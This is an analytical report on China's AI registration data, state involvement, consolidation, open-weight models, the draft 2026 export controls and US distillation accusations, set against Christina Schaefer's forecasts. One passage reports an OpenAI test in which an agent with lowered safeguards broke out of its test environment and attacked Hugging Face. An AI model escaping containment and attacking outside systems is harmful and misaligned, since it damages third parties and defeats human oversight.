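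But the largest companies were certainly duplicating one another's work. Schaefer thought this was "not necessarily a good thing" for China's competitiveness, and cited Robin Li's complaint about wasted resources. She suggested that companies did it because they feared giving rivals an advantage if they lost control of the underlying technology.

This is a hypothesis about motives, and we can't test it with the register, but it would explain the behaviour. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance compete in several businesses, and a company that rented its main model from a rival would depend on that rival's prices and goodwill.

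Schaefer ended her report more optimistically. She argued that fierce competition at home had produced TikTok, Temu and Shein, and that it would produce more AI tools that succeed abroad. But her examples include only platforms that survived that competition. She also called DeepSeek "more of an inevitability than an anomaly", which is easier to say in hindsight, since nothing in its three entries would have singled it out in advance. Her more modest claim, that DeepSeek came from a crowded and active industry, has much better support.

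### The state and foreign companies

The 22% figure uses a broad definition of state ties that includes state-owned enterprises, public research institutes, university companies, state media, and private firms in which a government fund holds a small stake. Schaefer classed Huawei and ByteDance as private and acknowledged that others would disagree. She called 22% "a general figure, not a hard number".

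The enterprises owned by the central government were mostly customers or partners. Schaefer looked into several of their models, and only China Mobile's appeared to have been developed in-house. The oil company PetroChina built its 70-billion-parameter Kunlun model with help from China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek. Soon after DeepSeek's release, the electricity company State Grid announced that it would improve its Guangming model by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Schaefer took this as a sign that Guangming was worse than DeepSeek. She thought such companies contributed money and a place to try AI on a large scale.

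China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom were the most active of these enterprises. Schaefer credited them with 75 tools in total, although her separate figures of 41, 38 and six add up to 85. She had warned readers to expect small errors and asked for corrections.

State laboratories did more original work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) and its affiliates had at least 30 entries, including Zidong Taichu, a foundation model with its own research academy. A joint venture between a CAS institute and the newspaper *People's Daily* registered Baize, which can scan text, video and audio for censorship and fraud prevention. In poorer regions, the state was sometimes the main backer. State-owned or state-funded enterprises registered three of the five tools in Inner Mongolia, and Schaefer imagined that nobody else there had both the money and the political motive.

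Qian reached a similar conclusion with later data. Private companies had led in developing and deploying models since 2023, while state bodies concentrated on specialised fields. Tongji University, for example, had a model for civil engineers, and public hospitals had registered five medical assistants. This is evidence against a centrally directed race, at least for products the public can use. Military projects and tools that companies use only internally don't have to register, so the state's share could be quite different there.

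Few foreign companies appeared in the register. Schaefer found 13 multinationals, and only Canva, the Australian design company, had registered a business tool. The others used AI to support products they already sold in China. IKEA had a shopping assistant, and GE Healthcare had a tool that answered questions about its equipment manuals. Schaefer attributed foreign companies' limited role to China's technical and regulatory barriers and to political risk in their home countries.

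### Checking the pace of growth

Schaefer estimated that the CAC was approving 250 to 300 tools a month. An earlier batch supports this estimate. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, the August 2024 deep synthesis list had 487 new entries. It came out just under two months after the previous list.

If the total had grown at Schaefer's rate from April 2025, it would have reached about 5,500 to 5,800 entries by November. Qian counted more than 6,000 by then. Both counts cover the deep synthesis and generative AI lists but not recommendation algorithms. They are not fully independent, because Qian partly used Trivium's data.

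The gap between them is mostly due to their different dates. Schaefer's spreadsheet was current to April, but the CAC had last updated the deep synthesis list on 12 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. The CAC then published four more batches, the last on 6 November. The comparison therefore covers nearly eight months of approvals for most of the data. Eight months at Schaefer's rate gives roughly 5,700 to 6,100.

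The size of the batches also fits Schaefer's estimate of the pace. By 1 November the generative AI list had 611 filed services and 306 registered applications, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025). If Qian's total was just over 6,000, the deep synthesis list must have had about 5,100 entries. Each of the four batches would then have added about 460, close to the 487 of August 2024. Schaefer's estimate was sound, but it measures how fast the CAC approved tools. Approval takes two to five months, according to Qian, so a surge of new products appears on the register late.

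### Has the industry consolidated?

Schaefer expected DeepSeek, Alibaba and perhaps ByteDance to pull ahead in foundation models, after which other companies would compete on applications. As this happened, she said, registrations of foundational tools would slow and registrations of tools for particular sectors would explode, though she gave no date.

Totals from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) allow a partial test. The table uses figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). "Registered applications" are those that call a model already on file.

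| Period | New filed services | New registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January–April 2026 | 120 | 95 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 |

Applications have grown much as Schaefer predicted. Local offices registered 520 in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 330 in all of 2025, and applications have outnumbered new filings since July.

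New filings have not slowed, however, with 497 in those ten months, already more than in all of 2025. The forecast could still be right, because a hospital's fine-tuned copy of Qwen counts as a filing just as a new foundation model does. If Schaefer was right about the copies, filings could keep rising while fewer companies trained models from scratch. A better test would be to count how many applications depend on DeepSeek, Qwen or Doubao. Anyone could do this by collecting the notices in which applications must display the name and number of the filed model they use, as the Cyberspace Administration of China requires.

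The evidence on individual developers is mixed. 01.AI, one of the seven start-ups that Triolo and Schaefer had considered central in 2024, began moving into business services in early 2025 and now builds them mainly with DeepSeek's models, according to Qian. Schaefer had expected this kind of retreat. But Zhipu and MiniMax have since listed their shares in Hong Kong, which gives them another source of money. Filings of new models also rose about six months after DeepSeek released R1, which suggests that its success at first attracted more developers.

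Qian also found that the leading developers filed fewer new models in 2025 and thought this probably reflected consolidation. The register is poor evidence for that, because it rarely records new versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, so a company that releases a stronger model every few months can look the same in the register as one that has stopped developing them.

Shortages of money and chips may reduce the number of Chinese AI companies more than DeepSeek's lead has so far. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 these companies were struggling with research costs and large investment commitments. The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres could also make start-ups more dependent on their bigger rivals. Schaefer thought Chinese companies were duplicating each other's models to avoid this kind of dependence.

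## Open models, export limits and the gap with the United States in 2026

In 2024 Triolo and Schaefer worried that Meta might stop publishing the open models that many Chinese developers depended on. By July 2025 Chinese companies were the main suppliers of open models. Schaefer said on the Trivium China podcast *Dueling AI Development Strategies* that China led the world in open-source AI, though not in AI as a whole, and that the United States had only one major open-weight model, Meta's Llama. She credited DeepSeek for China's lead, arguing that once the best model in China was free to download, nobody had a reason to pay for the second best, so DeepSeek's rivals had to publish their weights too.

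The podcast compared two government plans that came out three days apart. The American AI Action Plan covered innovation, data centres and relations with other countries. It encouraged open-weight models, but Schaefer thought this part "a little underbaked", because it relied mainly on giving universities access to compute. China's plan proposed putting the United Nations in charge of governing AI worldwide and helping poorer countries. She found the American attitude to allies condescending and the Chinese offer disingenuous, and doubted that India or Brazil would be keen to follow either.

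A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a directive on using AI at home. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, an unsigned note, described it as a plan for spreading AI through the whole economy. China may lose 100 to 200 million people by 2050, and the government hopes AI will help fewer workers produce more. The directive does not mention artificial general intelligence, although Trivium pointed out that DeepSeek is openly pursuing it and that a policy might follow. The directive also supports open-source projects, and Trivium thought DeepSeek's success had convinced Beijing that free models win users abroad.

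### What Beijing is balancing

On 16 July 2026 the start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was much closer to the best American models than many people had expected. Within days the *Financial Times* reported that China's Ministry of Commerce was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting exports of AI technology, possibly including model weights. Schaefer discussed both events on the Trivium China podcast. She thought Beijing was trying to balance competitiveness, security and controllability.

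Schaefer said China had hoped for 15 years to produce an alternative to American technology that other countries wanted. TikTok, Temu and Shein did well abroad, but they had to compete with richer American companies such as Meta and Amazon. Open-weight models have less competition. American labs sell secure, high-quality models at the frontier, where she saw no great Chinese competitor. But many companies want cheaper models that they can run and adjust themselves, and very few competitive American models meet that need. She called this a supply and demand problem and a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" for China. She expected demand to last longest in poorer countries, where start-ups and public institutions have little money.

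Schaefer was partly describing her own firm, Trivium, which uses AI to process documents in bulk. She said she did not care at all whether a model was Chinese if it was cheap, controllable and good enough. One company's habits are weak evidence about a market, but better evidence is now available. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Americans already used Chinese open-weight models widely because they were cheap, performed near the frontier and were easy to customise, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price and performance. The committee regards these models as a threat, so it had a reason to exaggerate how far they had spread, but less reason to admit that they were good value.

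Customers outside the United States had another reason to want models they could run themselves. In June the US government put Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls, which it later lifted, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*.

The second aim, security, is harder to achieve with open models. A company can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Schaefer imagined attackers using a Chinese model against China's own infrastructure, or against another country that would then blame China. To show what AI systems could do, she cited a recent OpenAI test in which an agent with lowered safeguards broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models.

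She also cited the incident as an argument for open models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American tools, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

Schaefer used "controllability" to mean the state's control over technology leaving China, not the control customers want over their models. She traced this concern to Meta's deal for Manus, an AI-agent company with Chinese roots. The deal showed regulators that they needed ways to refuse such transfers. As Chinese models approached the frontier, regulators also began to ask what foreign companies could learn from their weights.

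In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, Xi Jinping called first for open-source development and then for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control. Schaefer concluded that China had no intention of abandoning open source but would regulate AI much more heavily at home.

### Delaying the weights

Schaefer suggested that Beijing would impose a delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights, though she called this "just my guess". People could use a new model online immediately, but the developer would need a security assessment or a licence before releasing the weights for download. Moonshot had already done something similar by choice, posting K3's weights some days after launching the model.

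Schaefer took the reports that MOFCOM was leading the talks as a clue to how China might limit exports, because the ministry has only a few tools. One is a list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence for anything on it, as they do for rare earths. China had never used this list for anything like model weights, and Schaefer wondered whether posting weights online would count as an export.

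The other tool is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which MOFCOM manages with the Ministry of Science and Technology. It bans some exports and requires a licence for others. Beijing used it to prevent an unapproved transfer of TikTok and added battery-making technologies to it in July 2025, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

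On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to this catalogue. MOFCOM said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI-written malicious code, and was not targeting any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The table combines the ministry's statements, as reported in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), with details posted by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) summarises that post.

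| What a company sends abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Access to a model through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Large models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with over 2 trillion parameters, or among the world's ten most capable | Restricted |
| Models of any size trained on "important data" | Restricted |
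| Models trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
| Agents above a set level of performance | Restricted |
| Agents built mainly for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work | Banned |

Schaefer's guess was very close. As she did, the draft distinguishes between using a model online and obtaining the model itself. It is also fairly mild, since MOFCOM said most AI technologies could still be exported freely and promised simpler licensing for open-source technology.

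The draft does not clearly answer her question about weights. The exemption for public technology presumably covers models developers have already released. If it also covered new ones, a company could escape the rules by publishing its model. The CCTV-affiliated account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", which suggests that developers now need permission to publish at least some weights. Companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, while the ministries work on final rules. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

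### Four ways it could go wrong

Schaefer thought safeguards on open models were "desperately needed", but she called export licensing a terrible way to provide them.

Her first worry was speed, and she said she could almost guarantee that MOFCOM would not approve releases quickly. MOFCOM had been slow to license rare earths even when everyone involved wanted the sale, and the CAC's approvals for sending data abroad were a mess for two and a half years. A similar delay would do more harm in AI, where the market changes every two months. If the CCTV-affiliated account is right, DeepSeek and MiniMax needed less than a week, which is encouraging. But they are two of China's best-known developers, and a company with a restricted model may also need a full licence.

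Schaefer also pointed out that MOFCOM knows nothing about AI safety and that there is no agreed way to test for it. Officials had faced the same problem with data exports. They were told to let only safe data leave the country, but not what counted as safe. None of them wanted to be blamed for a mistake, so they stopped approving anything. The October draft solves only part of this problem. Officials can use its thresholds to decide which models to examine, but not which of those are safe to release, and the world's top ten will change with almost every major launch.

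The third danger was that Beijing would convince itself to keep model weights in China, which would destroy what Schaefer considered the country's one real advantage in the market. Others had similar fears. Two weeks before the draft came out, Fedasiuk predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. After its release, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing was making clear it could stop the outflow, though it was not doing so. The draft fits both readings, since it leaves most models alone and restricts the strongest.

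Schaefer's example of this kind of mistake was Beijing's response when Washington approved Nvidia chip sales to China. Beijing held back and emphasised self-sufficiency while Chinese AI companies were begging for every chip they could get. She called this an "ideological-ish" bet that made no sense for competitiveness.

She had argued much of the case for self-reliance herself in 2025. Officials had pleaded with Chinese companies for years to develop alternatives to American technology, she said, but the companies found it easier to buy American products. They began spending much more on research only after the US acted against Huawei and ZTE in 2018. Beijing also knew that Washington could cut off the chips again at any time. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) likewise describes an incentive for Chinese policymakers to commit further to a self-reliant chip supply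 chain.

The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres showed that Beijing's distrust was reasonable. It also meant the delay did more harm, because Chinese developers lost access to rented chips when they had few others to use. Self-reliance is a sensible goal for the next decade, but Schaefer is still right about the harm it does to Chinese AI companies now.

Finally, she worried that a shock, such as a major security breach, would frighten both governments into blocking any release they had not approved. She thought Chinese regulators, whom she called some of the most risk-averse people on the planet, were especially likely to overreact.

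### Demand and distillation

American officials had a different explanation for China's progress. On 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese companies of "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks", as quoted in Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026). He threatened to sanction them and add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The House Homeland Security Committee later found that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models.

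Schaefer did not deny that Chinese labs do this. She thought Bessent was looking for grounds to go after Chinese models and had not yet settled on any. She also thought the charge reflected an old Washington assumption that a popular Chinese technology must be a fluke or the result of cheating.

Schaefer's emphasis on demand explains why customers choose cheap open models, but not how companies with a fraction of the American labs' resources can build them. Distillation may be part of the answer. The House committee treated demand and distillation as compatible, since it made both findings in the same report. If the committee is right about distillation, China's position in this market depends partly on access to American models, which American companies can restrict.

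According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models in October and blocked changes to conversation histories, a technique that had helped users extract the models' reasoning. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that by late November such safeguards and the new chip rule were together delaying Chinese releases, including Zhipu's GLM-5.5. The delays are some evidence that distillation mattered, but it is hard to tell how much because the two measures came within weeks of each other.

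Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would by itself lengthen the time between its major releases from the usual six months to 12 months or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

In July Schaefer had been more interested in whether Washington could stop Americans from using Chinese models, and she doubted it. When the US banned products from the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky in 2024, it did not have to keep banning others, because Russia had no other software that Americans much wanted. China has a strong technology industry, so if Washington banned one popular product, another would soon follow. Some people argued that the government only had to make Chinese models look risky enough to scare off large companies. Schaefer was not sure this would work when so many customers wanted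 the models and had few alternatives.

So far Washington has not tried a general ban. By mid-October it had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, and Zhou described a mix of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American open models. The House committee's first recommendation was to build an American alternative, the remedy Schaefer's argument suggests.

Yet the chip rule, the most damaging American measure of the autumn, slows developers whether or not they have American customers, and strong demand for their models cannot protect them. Schaefer said little about this possibility in July. The pressure may not keep growing, however. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says Washington will probably end up somewhere between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly.

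### How large is the gap?

Schaefer said that Kimi K3 had brought Chinese models closer to the frontier, but that they were still "relatively far behind the leading edge". She did not quantify the gap.

Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Froman in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model anywhere. But he answered Moonshot's claim by citing a joint evaluation by the American and British governments, which suggests that he thought the claim went too far. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) credits Chinese models with 90% of the capabilities of an American one. The figure is useful to a customer comparing prices, but it cannot be converted into a lag in months, and the last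 10% may include the hardest and most valuable tasks.

Schaefer's judgement is therefore plausible but too vague to test. It contradicts the House committee's phrase "near-frontier performance" less than it seems to, since a model can be good enough to sort invoices and still be far behind at finding flaws in software. The United States clearly still leads, but it is much less certain whether its lead is shorter than the one to two years people estimated in 2024. The delays reported in November could lengthen the lead.

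Schaefer also suspected that the debate might be about the wrong thing. She compared it to the panic over the 5G race, when Americans worried that China had more base stations and better rural coverage. The move from 4G to 5G turned out to matter little to ordinary users and mostly affected businesses. When she recently asked a college class who had heard of the 5G race, nobody raised a hand.

She suggested how AI could go the same way. In a year and a half, most companies might choose a model that does what they need and keep it for a couple of years. It would then hardly matter if a Chinese regulator took six months to approve the release of new weights. This seems to conflict with her warning that slow licences would be disastrous in a market that changes every two months, but she was describing two possible futures and did not claim to know which would come.

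If companies settle down in this way, the American chip rule will also do less commercial harm, because it cannot affect weights that customers have already downloaded. Governments would still care about the most advanced models, which Schaefer expected to remain a matter of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. AsiaOne reported that Beijing is already worried about what models such as Anthropic's Mythos could do in a cyberattack. The year and a half in Schaefer's forecast ends in early 2028.
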